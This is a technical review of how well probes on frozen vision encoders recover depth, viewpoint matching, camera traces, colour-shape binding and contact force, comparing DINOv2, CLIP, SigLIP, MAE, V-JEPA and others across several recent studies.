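DINOv2 has the best score in every column. The paper calls Stable Diffusion a close second, which is true of surface normals, but on depth it comes fourth for rooms and sixth for objects. The depth maps from CLIP and MAE were blurry and seemed to rest on rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Such rules help a probe somewhat in rooms, where the floor is nearly always at the bottom of the picture, but much less with objects in arbitrary poses. CLIP's estimates of surface normals, which could pass for blurry but correct on rooms, were plainly wrong on objects.

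A convolutional probe trained on about 24,000 images could learn something about depth by itself. The study didn't test an untrained encoder to show how much, but its CLIP result gives a rough idea. The same probe, trained on the same data, had nearly three times as much error with CLIP as with DINOv2, so most of DINOv2's lead must come from its features. Some of its lead on NYUv2 may come from how its training images were chosen, because Oquab and colleagues selected them using several existing datasets, including NYUv2. That would not explain the lead on NAVI.

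Across models, scores on depth and surface normals are correlated at above 0.82. But the errors that the two DINOv2 probes make on NYUv2 correlate at only 0.37 from image to image and 0.13 from pixel to pixel. If both probes were reading from something like a single 3D map of the visible surface, we would expect their errors to coincide more often. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the two tasks depend on different visual cues.

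### What went wrong with CLIP

Language supervision is the obvious possible explanation, and several comparisons in the appendix bear on it. A CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset had almost the same depth error on NYUv2 as OpenAI's (0.935 metres), so OpenAI's private training data is not the cause. Stable Diffusion was also trained on LAION's captions but did far better. SigLIP, which doesn't use CLIP's softmax over the batch, still did poorly.

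Changing the architecture produced the largest improvement. A CLIP model built on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an error of 0.529 metres, close to DINO's, and adding stronger image distortions during training lowered it to 0.478. But among models trained on class labels, ConvNeXt did worse than the transformer (0.511 against 0.424), so it is not better at depth in general. El Banani and colleagues still think the training objective is probably the main cause of CLIP's poor depth results, though they acknowledge that no single factor explains them. It seems safer to conclude only that this probe cannot recover detailed depth from the patch tokens of a vision transformer trained with CLIP's loss. That loss does not directly train a patch token to describe its own location, and a convolutional network may keep local information in place anyway. The point about convolutional networks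 is a guess, and testing it would require models trained under matched conditions.

### Matching points between two views

If an encoder represented surfaces in three dimensions, the same spot on a toy car should have similar vectors in two photographs taken from different sides. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training anything. For each patch $p$ in one image, they found its nearest neighbour $q_0$ and second-nearest neighbour $q_1$ in the other image by cosine distance $D$, and scored the match by

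$$r=1-\frac{D(p,q_0)}{D(p,q_1)}$$

A distinctive point whose two best candidates lie at distances of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.75. A point on a chair leg with candidates at 0.10 and 0.11 scores about 0.09, because the match is ambiguous. The researchers kept the 1,000 best matches per image pair and counted how many fell close enough to the true location.

On NAVI, where the background changes between the photographs as well as the angle, 90.6% of matches from DINOv2's last layer were correct for rotations below 30°, and 32.0% for rotations between 90° and 120°. Stable Diffusion fell from 91.2% to 11.1% at its best layer, and SAM from 88.2% to 12.7%. Even turning the camera about its own axis, which leaves the visible surface unchanged, led to many wrong matches. The fall was as steep on pairs of indoor views from the ScanNet dataset. Stable Diffusion matched 66.4% of points correctly when the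 views were within 15° of each other, and 8.4% beyond 60°. No model exceeded 15% in that last group. (The paper's text names DINOv2 as the best on wide angles in rooms, but in its own appendix MiDaS is slightly ahead, at 14.3%, with the benefit of a larger network.)

The errors behind these failures help explain why earlier reports found the same features very good at semantic matching, such as finding the left ear of one dog given the left ear of another. When the viewpoint changed a lot, Stable Diffusion's features matched chair legs to chair legs and seat corners to seat corners, but often to the wrong leg or corner. On aeroplanes, they confused the left and right stabilisers with each other but still located the vertical one, which has a similar shape and a different orientation. A feature that combines the kind of part with its position in the picture would produce this pattern. It would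 also score well on most semantic benchmarks, because photographers tend to take faces from the front and cars from the side, so "the wheel on the left" is usually the same wheel in both pictures.

Nearest-neighbour matching is a very limited way to read information from patch tokens. It fails to tell the legs apart, but a trained probe might be able to do so from the same tokens.

### Two later tests of geometry

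In *Feat2GS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured geometry without any 3D labels. They used two to seven photographs of a scene to train a two-layer network that turns the feature at each pixel into a 3D Gaussian, a small coloured blob with a position, size, shape and opacity. A renderer draws the blobs from a camera position not used in training, and the test is how closely the drawing matches a real photograph from there. In one version, the features determine the blobs' geometry while training adjusts the colours freely. In another, the features determine only the colours. On DTU, a set of objects with dense 3D scans, the quality of the rendered views had correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 with three measures of 3D accuracy.

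The ranking for geometry differs a good deal from that of 2024. RADIO, an encoder trained to imitate DINOv2, CLIP and SAM together, came first. MASt3R and DUSt3R, which learned from 3D data to predict the position of every pixel in space, came next. Stable Diffusion was worst on most measures. CLIP and DINOv2 roughly tied. Averaged over the six main datasets, the rendered views had a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.61 decibels with CLIP's features and 19.59 with DINOv2's. Scores ranged only from 19.44 for Stable Diffusion to 19.73 for RADIO, a difference of about 7% in squared error. Pixel coordinates and colours alone scored 15.0, so adding any of the encoders improves the score much more than switching from the worst encoder to the best.

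CLIP probably does better here because the task is different. El Banani and colleagues trained one probe on many images and tested it on new ones, so a feature had to represent the same depth in every room. Chen and colleagues fit a new network to each scene, initialized from a DUSt3R point cloud. The features only have to distinguish places in that scene consistently across a handful of views. CLIP's patch tokens could do that without encoding depth in a general way.

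Every encoder did worse on colours than the plain coordinates and pixel values, scoring 18.1 decibels or less against 18.8. MAE kept textures sharpest. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to MAE's training, which crops images but doesn't change their colours.

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) probes models trained on video. The probe, a four-block transformer, takes frozen features from four frames and predicts depth, the camera's position for each frame, and a 3D point for each pixel in a coordinate system shared by all the frames. It trains on turntable-style videos of objects (CO3Dv2) and on large, cluttered scenes (DL3DV), with labels from the reconstruction model VGGT. The comparisons are DINOv2, a control that processes each frame separately, and Fast3R, a strong reference trained on 3D data. Higher pose scores are better.

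| Features | Objects: points | Objects: depth | Objects: pose | Scenes: points | Scenes: depth | Scenes: pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video encoder) | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

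DINOv2 matches or beats V-JEPA on depth but falls well behind on everything that requires relating one frame to another. The design of the comparison favors V-JEPA, a video model that has already exchanged information between frames, whereas DINOv2 leaves the probe to do all of this in four blocks. The table therefore mainly shows how hard it is for a small probe to extract the geometry, and gives little evidence about whether DINOv2's tokens for the four frames jointly contain it.

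WAN2.1-14B learned only from video, yet it beat Fast3R on scenes on every measure shown. CogVideoX, an older video generator, trailed V-JEPA on points and pose in both datasets, so learning to generate video does not guarantee such results. Huang and colleagues compared public models that differ in data, size and training all at once, and they warn that they cannot attribute the differences in performance to any one of these factors.

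### Which findings from 2024 have held up

Huang and colleagues, using a different probe and different data, also found that DINOv2 is strong at depth from a single image, at least when a trained probe has to work on new images. They found the same weakness across viewpoints, in that simple probes have trouble relating DINOv2's features from one view to those from another.

Stable Diffusion's second place has not held up. Part of the reason may be that a diffusion model has no single obvious output to probe. The researcher has to choose a layer and an amount of noise to add to the image, and these choices greatly affect the results. In El Banani and colleagues' matching test on NAVI, moving from Stable Diffusion's best block to the last one tested cut the share of correct matches for small changes in viewpoint from 91.2% to 33.9%. Huang and colleagues found that middle layers with a little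 noise worked best in every video generator they tried.

The 2024 study also found that MiDaS, which was trained on depth, did no better than the best models trained on images alone. That result now seems to apply to depth maps, but perhaps not to 3D data in general. MiDaS and DUSt3R use the same encoder architecture and similar amounts of training data, but DUSt3R's features gave better geometry in *Feat2GS*. Chen and colleagues suggest that predicting points in a shared coordinate system, as DUSt3R does, encourages consistent features, because a point's coordinates stay the same when the camera moves, whereas its depth changes.

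None of these comparisons includes DINOv3. Gram anchoring improved its patch tokens, so there is good reason to expect better dense depth from it than from DINOv2. There is less reason to expect it to solve matching across wide angles, because the anchoring loss never compares different views of the same object.

### Coarse and fine questions about depth

CLIP's depth error looks much worse than DINOv2's, but how much worse depends on how precise the task requires the depth to be. El Banani and colleagues also report the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a given ratio of the true depth. For a surface 2 metres away, predictions between 1.6 and 2.5 metres count as correct under the strictest ratio (1.25), and predictions between about 1 and 3.9 metres count as correct under the loosest (1.25³, or about 1.95).

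| Allowed ratio on NYUv2 | CLIP (%) | DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 52.1 | 93.4 |
| 1.56 | 81.7 | 99.4 |
| 1.95 | 93.7 | 99.9 |

The gap shrinks from 41 points to 6. Judging which of two objects is nearer is an even coarser task, and a trained head on CLIP's features gets it right about 85% of the time, in a test covered in the later discussion of language models as readers. The two results are compatible because ordering two objects doesn't require estimating distance in metres, and a rule such as "lower in the picture means closer" would answer many of the questions. It is therefore too strong to say that CLIP does not encode depth, but saying that it does would mislead anyone who wants to build a depth map from it.

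### Traces of the camera and of image processing

Unlike depth, the compression setting of an image file is not part of the scene, and people often cannot see it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear probes for properties like this on 47 frozen encoders. Of these, 24 were trained on images with text (CLIP, SigLIP and relatives), 11 on class labels, and 12 by self-supervision (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3).

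To test for traces of processing, researchers altered ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG settings, three levels of sharpening, three amounts of resizing or four interpolation methods, chosen at random. The best image-text models identified the JPEG setting, the sharpening and the resizing more than 80% of the time, where chance is 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to identify. The self-supervised models generally did worst.

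Probing for camera properties needs more care, because people photograph different things with different cameras. For example, a probe can predict a long lens by recognising a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their camera data and put each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. They then masked the central 95% of every image, which left the encoders almost unable to classify its content. From the remaining border, probes on all the image-text models predicted the camera's manufacturer (one of nine) correctly more than 20% of the time, and on some models more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy rose with less masking, which suggests that probes use the subject of the picture when it is visible.

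To test whether the traces that probes can read have any effect, Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in the vector space, varying the processing but keeping the photographs the same. For a test image of a dog, for example, one condition gave the stored dog images the same JPEG setting as the test image and all other stored images a different one. Another condition reversed this. Accuracy changed markedly between such conditions for many image-text models and some ConvNeXt classifiers, and changed least for self-supervised models. JPEG compression produced the largest changes. The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore uses the compression trace in the sense defined earlier, because changing the compression changes its answers.

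When the processing was unrelated to the class, however, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. The trace mainly harms accuracy when it correlates with the labels. This could happen if, for example, one hospital supplied most of the images of a disease and saved its files differently from the others.

To test for camera traces, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice under the same conditions, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the system had to find the matching one from the other camera in a collection. Some encoders were almost perfect when the wrong answers also came from the other type of camera, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. Nearly all the phones were from 2018 or later and the cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the encoders may be responding to the age of the equipment rather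 than to whether it is a phone.

Training partly explains this. CLIP's training hardly distorts images, so unlike DINO's it does not push the encoder to ignore such changes. Ramos and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on about 15 million images with and without colour distortions like DINOv2's. The distortions greatly reduced both how accurately probes could identify processing and how much processing affected classification, but their effect on camera traces was weaker and less consistent. Distortions cannot explain all the differences between encoders, because SigLIP also trains without heavy distortions and still carries less information about JPEG settings than some other image-text models.

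## How layer, token and pooling decide what can be read

Anyone who probes an encoder has to choose which layers and tokens the probe reads. El Banani and colleagues gave their depth probe every patch token from several layers. Many other studies probe a single vector for the whole image, usually the last layer's summary token or the average of its patch tokens. When such a probe fails, the encoder may lack the information, or reducing several hundred tokens to one vector may have made it unreadable.

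### A small target in a crowded scene

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) separated these possibilities by freezing the encoder and changing only the readout. Their main test images show one small target among 10 to 50 other shapes on a white canvas. The target is a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, which makes six classes. No other object combines one of those colours with one of those shapes, but every scene includes decoys that share the target's colour or shape, so the readout has to find the one object that has both.

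The SigLIP encoder turns each image into a 27 × 27 grid of 729 patch tokens, each a vector of 1,152 numbers. One readout averages all the tokens, and another uses SigLIP's own summary embedding. The "foveated" readout is an attentive probe with a single learned query, the same for every image, trained without the target's location. An oracle readout uses that location to average only the tokens that overlap the target. Each readout feeds a classifier trained on 6,000 images.

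For the test, the researchers edited each image so that the target swapped its colour, its shape or both with other objects. They counted a success only if the reader classified both the original and the edited image correctly, which guessing would achieve 1 time in 36 (2.8%).

| Readout | Linear classifier (%) | Small network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's summary embedding | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Average of all patch tokens | 2.8 | 3.5 |
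| Foveated | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Oracle | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The results for CLIP and SigLIP 2 are similar. Across all three encoders, global readouts scored at most 8.7%, while the foveated readout scored at least 93.5%.

Accuracy on unedited scenes makes the problem look milder. With 10 to 19 distractors, a linear classifier on the average token was right 62.8% of the time, where chance is 17%, but it did this by something like counting. When the number of decoys with the target's shape went from one to three, the accuracy of the average-token readout (now with the small network) rose by 28.4 points. It fell by 24.9 points when decoys with the other target shape increased by the same amount. Exchanging colours and shapes leaves all such counts unchanged, so a readout that relies on them gives the same answer for both images and must get one wrong.

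SigLIP's summary embedding is an attention-weighted pool of the patch tokens, but it did no better than the plain average, so attention alone doesn't solve the problem. SigLIP's pooling weights come from training on captions, whereas the foveated probe learns a query for this task.

### Why averaging hides the target

Suppose an edit changes $M$ of the $N$ patch tokens, by $\overline{\Delta x}$ on average, and hardly affects the rest. The average token then moves by

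$$\Delta z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta x_i\approx\frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}$$

CLIP at a resolution of 336 pixels has 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. If the target covers four of them, averaging over all the tokens shrinks the shift to 1/144 of its original size and its square to 1/20,736. The foveated readout scales the shift by the share of attention that falls on the target, so if 90% of the weight is there, about 90% of the shift survives.

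A small shift alone would do no harm, because a linear probe can compensate with larger weights, but the distractors also move the average. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each of $K$ distractors also covers $M$ tokens, and that redrawing the distractors changes the mean of each one's tokens independently with variance $v$. The variance of the overall average is then $K(M/N)^2v$, while the squared shift from the target is $(M/N)^2\lVert\overline{\Delta x}\rVert^2$. Their ratio is $Kv/\lVert\overline{\Delta x}\rVert^2$, which doesn't depend on $M/N$ and grows in proportion to the number of distractors.

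Michalkiewicz and colleagues measure this ratio directly. They rescale every coordinate of a readout to unit variance and compute the nuisance-to-signal ratio

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{\mathbb E_{G}\Big[\frac1d\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}_{I\in G}\,\tilde z_j(I)\Big]}{\mathbb E_{(I,I')}\Big[\frac1d\lVert\tilde z(I')-\tilde z(I)\rVert^2\Big]}$$

Here $I'$ is the edited version of image $I$, with a different label, and $G$ is a group of images that share a target but have different distractors. For the average token, the ratio is 6.97 with 10 to 19 distractors and 15.40 with 40 or more. The number of distractors roughly triples between those two ranges, so the ratio grows somewhat more slowly than in the simplified case. For the foveated readout, the ratio stays near 0.30.

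The paper treats a ratio of 1 as the point where nuisance outweighs signal, but the numerator is a variance and the denominator a squared difference. The squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance, so an edit that moved the vector as far as redrawing the distractors would have a ratio of 0.5. Judged against 0.5 instead of 1, the global embeddings do even worse and the foveated readout has a smaller margin.

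The way the edits work adds a difficulty that the $M/N$ argument leaves out. Suppose each token is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. If a red circle and a yellow star exchange colours, the circle's tokens lose red and gain yellow, the star's do the opposite, and the average stays the same. The average can change only to the extent that tokens also depend on the combination of colour and shape. A second task in the study, with only black shapes, fits this explanation. Its edit changes the target's shape without an exchange, and the average token reaches 58.9%, where guessing gives 25% (the foveated readout reaches 93.7%). The comparison is only suggestive, because that task also has just two classes and no decoys.

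### Does the attentive probe work out the answer itself?

The foveated probe is trained, so it may have learned to combine colour and shape itself instead of finding them already combined in the tokens. Its small size makes this less likely. With a linear classifier it has 8,070 trainable parameters, including 1,152 in the query, while the small network on the average token has about 148,000 and still scores 3.5%. The oracle, which is given the target's location, applies a linear classifier to the target's own tokens and is right on both images 99.3% of the time, so colour and shape are easy to read at that location.

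The objection still has some merit. Suppose the query gives a token 4 points for the target colour and 4 for the target shape. A target token scores 8 and a decoy token, which matches only one, scores 4, so after the softmax the target token has $e^4\approx 55$ times the decoy token's weight. The query can therefore find the conjunction, provided that each token holds the colour and shape of whatever is at its own position, as pixels also do. The result shows that SigLIP preserves the pairing of colour and shape by location, in a form that a very small reader can use. It is much weaker evidence that SigLIP represents each object as a unit. An untrained encoder would show how much of the 93.5% comes from training, but the study doesn't include one.

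The pairing may still be present in the average despite the 3.5% score, since a stronger reader with more than 6,000 training images might extract some of it.

The objection is more serious for some probes than for others, because papers use the name "attentive probe" for readers of very different power. *Attention, Please!* puts about a dozen variants into one framework. The simplest has a single query and no other attention parameters, like the foveated probe. The one V-JEPA's developers use for evaluation amounts to a complete transformer block. In between, the usual multi-head design maps every token through a learned key matrix, which takes about 590,000 parameters for tokens of 768 numbers. The paper's own proposal, "efficient probing", drops this matrix and learns each query directly in the space of the tokens. Twelve queries then need 9,216 parameters, plus a value matrix that both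 designs have. The two can produce the same attention, because the larger design uses only the product of the key matrix and the query. Success with the smaller probe is more convincing evidence about the encoder. The paper also reports that queries that attend mainly to the object contribute more to accuracy than those with diffuse attention, which suggests that these probes gain by selecting tokens and do not depend much on background cues.

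### Two questions about one photograph

Coloured shapes on a white canvas are an artificial test, so Michalkiewicz and colleagues built another from natural photographs. Each of its 11,251 question pairs is about one image with two objects of the same kind, such as a brown animal above a white one. The questions are "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?", and a reader must answer both correctly, choosing from ten colours. A learned linear map now computes the attention query from SigLIP's text embedding of the question, so attention can select different tokens for each question.

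A classifier that received only the question got 2.3% of the pairs right. Adding the summary embedding raised this to 3.8%, and adding the average token raised it to 4.3%. The foveated readout reached 17.0% and the oracle 33.0%. If the two answers in a pair were independent, these last two scores would correspond to single-question accuracies of about 41% and 57%. The attention was concentrated, with an effective spread of about five of the 729 tokens.

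The improvement is large in relative terms, but the probe still fails on most pairs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute part of the oracle's low score to noisy labels and objects with several colours. They also take the gap between the foveated readout and the oracle as a sign that the tokens contain information the probe can't extract. That inference depends on how the oracle works. The main text describes it as averaging the tokens inside the object's box, but the appendix describes cropping the box from the image and enlarging it to full size. If the appendix is right, the encoder processes an enlarged view of the object, and 33.0% is not an upper bound on what the original tokens contain.

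SigLIP 2 did better, scoring 25.4% with the foveated readout and 37.8% with the oracle. Its global readouts stayed at 3.9%, so a test that used only global embeddings would have missed the improvement. The gains make sense given its training, in which a decoder described image regions from the patch tokens.

### Which layer to read

People usually attach a reader to the last layer, mostly by convention. By the data processing inequality, its tokens can't contain more information about the scene than those of earlier layers, but they may be easier or harder to read.

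Perception Encoder, a family of image and video encoders from 2025, was initially trained only to match images and videos with text. This training produced strong features for many tasks, including document questions, object detection and depth estimation, but the best features for these tasks were in intermediate layers. Two further versions were tuned to bring those features to the output, one for use with a language model and the other for tasks that need a prediction at every location. The tuned models were competitive with the best of their time. With a language model of 8 billion parameters, the first version scored 94.6 on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents.

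A likely reason is that the contrastive loss is computed from one vector for the whole image, so the last layers can lose local detail as they compute that vector. Kaiming He and colleagues offered a similar explanation for MAE, whose last layers seemed to specialise in reconstruction. Probing only the output of such a model will underestimate what can be read out of it.

Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, trained probes on V-JEPA 2.1 to predict the force between a gripper and the object it touches. V-JEPA 2.1 is a video encoder that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. With the layer that did best on validation scenes, predicted and measured force had a correlation of 0.53 for the largest version of the model and 0.50 for a smaller one. In a separate experiment in the same study, a probe on the final block reached 0.43. In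 contrast, the video generators they tested had nearly the same correlation at every depth.

Choosing the layer by its score gives the probe an extra degree of freedom, so the layer should be chosen on images kept out of the final test. Tristram and colleagues chose the layer on validation scenes, but pooled those scenes with the test scenes for their main figures. On the test scenes alone, V-JEPA's score falls from 0.53 to 0.50.

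### Nearest neighbours, linear probes and attention

The choice of reader can also change which encoder looks best. In *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) applied several readers to 14 frozen encoders on five collections of satellite and aerial images, using 10% of the images for training. The nearest-neighbour reader labels an image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar vectors. It has no weights to learn, so every direction counts according to how much the vectors vary along it, whereas a linear probe can ignore directions that don't help. The figures below are averages of the paper's results for the five collections.

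| Encoder | Training | Nearest neighbours (%) | Linear probe (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (Large) | Matching views, predicting hidden patches' features | 89.0 | 94.6 | 5.5 |
| CLIP (Large) | Matching images with text | 84.7 | 93.3 | 8.6 |
| DINO (Base) | Matching views | 83.9 | 92.8 | 8.9 |
| MAE (Base) | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 72.7 | 87.5 | 14.8 |
| I-JEPA (Huge) | Predicting hidden patches' features | 69.0 | 88.8 | 19.8 |
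| MAE (Large) | Reconstructing hidden pixels | 66.8 | 89.7 | 22.9 |

CLIP leads the large MAE by 18 points with nearest neighbours but by less than 4 with a linear probe. MAE Large scores about 6 points lower than MAE Base with nearest neighbours and about 2 points higher with a linear probe, so whether scaling MAE appears to help or hurt depends on the readout method.

Attention made little difference here. The accuracy of an efficient probe with 32 queries differed from the linear probe's by less than a point on average for every encoder but one. This is consistent with the result for the coloured shapes, because a label such as "forest" or "airport" describes most of the image, so there is less to gain from picking out a few tokens. The training sets also had only 210 to 3,150 images, which makes it hard to learn good queries.

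The exception was a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images, which gained 6.0 points. Its summary token described scenes poorly. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs, replacing the summary token with the average of the patch tokens raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 72.7% to 84.9%. The same change left the ordinary DINOv3 at 95.2%. The satellite version was still 10.3 points less accurate, so the choice of token explained only part of its poor performance.

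The choice of token can change which encoder scores higher. In nearest-neighbour tests, SatMAE, a masked autoencoder trained on satellite images, is about level with the large MAE on the summary token (0.2 points behind on average) and 12 points ahead on the average patch token. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this change mainly to a sharp drop in MAE's score when patch tokens are averaged. With trained probes, SatMAE scores lower than MAE on either kind of token.

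### What gets in the way in masked models

Predicting hidden patches requires information about each patch's position, and the tokens of models trained this way seem to retain it. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) examined the directions along which patch tokens vary most across ImageNet. In every model it tested that was trained to predict hidden patches, including MAE, I-JEPA, DINOv2 and DINOv3, some of the leading directions separated left from right or top from bottom. DINO and the supervised DeiT III showed no such pattern.

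To identify these directions automatically, they compared photographs with synthetic noise images. For a given direction and place in the grid, let $P$ be the share of photographs in which the token's component along the direction is positive, and $Q$ the same share for noise. Their score for one place is

$$s=\frac{2\,[PQ+(1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}$$

which is 1 when the component has the same sign in every image of both kinds. Such a direction responds to where the patch is and ignores what the image shows. If the sign is a coin flip for both kinds of image, the score is about 0.71, so their cutoff of 0.75 for removing a direction lies only a little above an uninformative result. Every model trained with masking had at least two directions above the cutoff, and the other two models had none. In most of the masked models the highest score fell after the early layers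 and rose again near the output, which is another reason to be wary of the last layer. In MAE it was high throughout.

Position information in tokens affects some readout methods more than others. Suppose each token is the sum of a content part with squared length 1 and a position part with squared length 2, at right angles to each other. Two patches of grass in different corners, with unrelated position parts, have a cosine similarity of 1/3. A patch of grass and a patch of dog at the same position in two photographs, with unrelated content parts, have a similarity of 2/3. Nearest-neighbour search therefore matches the grass to the dog instead of the other patch of grass. A linear probe avoids this error by giving the position directions zero weight.

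Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues removed the high-scoring directions with a fixed projection that required no training. The benefit was greatest for TokenCut, a method that finds the main object by grouping similar patches. On the ECSSD dataset, its overlap with the true outline rose from 66.1% to 78.1% for CAPI, a masked model that predicts cluster labels, and from 63.9% to 72.6% for DINOv2. For MAE it rose by only a point. Some of the gain may have come from using the principal directions to decide which group was the foreground, which the corrected version also did. The researchers left trained heads out of these tests, reasoning that a head can learn to compensate and hide the problem.

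The correction added at most 1.3 points to whole-image classification by nearest neighbours among patches. Position therefore can't account for most of the 15 to 23 point gap between the two readers for MAE in the table above. Averaging over the full grid should also remove most of the position information, since every image has the same set of positions. The gap more likely comes from other information that helps with filling in patches but has little to do with the class, such as colour and layout, though none of these studies isolates it.

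Whether position is noise also depends on the task. A probe that has to find "the above animal" needs some position information in the tokens.

### A property that better readers did not recover

With the coloured shapes, a better readout turned near-total failure into near-total success. It is tempting to expect the same elsewhere, and the force study is a useful corrective. Tristram and colleagues used a probe that applies one linear score to every patch token and takes the maximum:

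$$\hat u_t=\max_k\,(w\cdot z_{t,k}+b)$$

This reader can pick out a gripper's fingertip in a cluttered kitchen, so averaging can't be why it fails to read out the force. It was trained on two datasets that pair video with force measurements, one of people opening drawers and doors with an instrumented gripper (Hoi!) and one of robots performing more than 140 tasks (RH20T).

The probes detected contact easily but predicted how hard the gripper pushed much less well. On images from the gripper's camera, a probe on DINOv3 scored a moment with contact higher than one without it about 90% of the time, although DINOv3 processes each frame alone. For force, predictions from the best model, V-JEPA 2.1, had a correlation with the measured values of 0.53 on Hoi! and 0.20 on RH20T, and explained at most 17% of the variance during contact. The 0.53 comes partly from the start and end of contact. During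 contact above 2 newtons, the correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.27 for V-JEPA 2.1 and from 0.41 to 0.13 for DINOv3.

Several changes to the reader failed to help. Rescaling V-JEPA's predictions to fit the test data as well as possible raised the explained variance only to 19%, and no other model got above 6% on Hoi! that way. Retraining the probe with three different loss functions did not improve it. Giving the DINOv3 probe the differences between neighbouring frames lowered its correlation from 0.41 to 0.32. A maximum over tokens cannot combine evidence from several places, so a richer reader might still do somewhat better, but none of these changes produced a gain like the jump from 3.5% to 93.5%.

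Fine-tuning the encoder had more effect. When Tristram and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA on RH20T's force labels, the correlation at its final block rose from 0.19 to 0.33 on that dataset, compared with 0.20 at the best frozen layer. The videos therefore contain cues to force that are hard to read from the frozen model. On Hoi!, with a newly trained probe, the correlation at the final block rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Tristram and colleagues take this as a sign that force supervision carries over to new data, and they may be right. But the frozen model's best layer had already reached about 0.52, so on Hoi! the fine-tuning may mostly have moved information to the output, much as tuning did in Perception Encoder.

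## Attribute binding in CLIP when text is the reader

Suppose a picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle. An encoder detects the attributes if a reader can tell from its vectors that orange, blue, a square and a triangle are all present. It binds them if the reader can also tell that the square is orange and the triangle is blue. The captions "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle" use the same words, so detection alone can't determine which one is correct.

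CLIP is bad at matching pictures with captions like these. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) compared images with correct and rearranged captions, and found that CLIP often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. This is unsurprising given CLIP's training, because a batch of web captions rarely contains the right caption with its adjectives swapped. A model can therefore ignore which adjective goes with which noun with little effect on its training loss.

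That finding did not show where the failure occurs. Information about which colour goes with which shape might be missing from the image vectors, missing from the text vectors, or present in both but in forms that cosine similarity cannot match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, argue for the third possibility.

### Captions and probes on the same vectors

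Koishigarina and colleagues run their main tests on three synthetic datasets with two objects per scene. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals with unnatural surfaces, but the left animal is always blue or grass and the right one always red or stone, so a probe could get the answer from position. To remove this shortcut, they made PUG:SPARE, which has 12 animals in 8 colours, with any colour able to appear on either side.

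The caption test measured how often CLIP scored an image's own caption above the same caption with the colours swapped. Chance is 50%. For the probes, the researchers trained a separate linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its colour from the frozen global embedding. The test scenes showed combinations of two coloured objects that were absent from training. The last column gives caption matching results after a correction explained below.

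| Dataset | Caption matching | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | Caption matching, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

(Another table in the paper gives 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50 for uncorrected matching on the test scenes.) Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that CLIP encodes binding in both images and text, and that the problem lies in the alignment between the two.

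### What the probes establish

The paper compares the probes with blind guessing among eight colours, which would be right 12% of the time. A fairer baseline is a reader that detects both colours but doesn't know which object has which. In CLEVR, the two objects share a colour in one scene out of eight, where this reader is always right, and in the rest it has an even chance. Its expected accuracy is

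$$\tfrac18+\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12\approx 0.56$$

On PUG:SPARE, where colours never repeat, it is 0.50. The probes are still far above these figures.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained CLIP's architecture from random weights to list the colours in a CLEVR scene without assigning them to objects. Probes on this encoder reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The image result supports their argument, because it is 30 points below CLIP's. The text result fits it less well. An encoder that had discarded the pairing of colours with objects would score about 0.56, so this one evidently kept much of it, even though its training neither required nor penalised doing so. CLIP's perfect score on text is therefore weaker evidence of what CLIP's own training contributed. A probe on an untrained copy would have helped to show how much of the pairing comes from the architecture.

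A separate probe for each object cannot do the binding itself, because the probes can succeed only if the embedding contains something that depends on the pairing, such as an extra component for "orange square". If the embedding were just a sum of colour parts and shape parts, swapping the colours would leave it unchanged, as with the average token in the previous section, and no set of probes could tell the two scenes apart.

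The separate probes do supply the identity of the object in question, and they make it possible to learn each pairing as its own label. CLEVR has only 3 × 8 = 24 pairings of shape and colour, and the embedding has 768 coordinates. The results would look the same if CLIP had one feature for each familiar pairing and no general way to attach a colour to an object.

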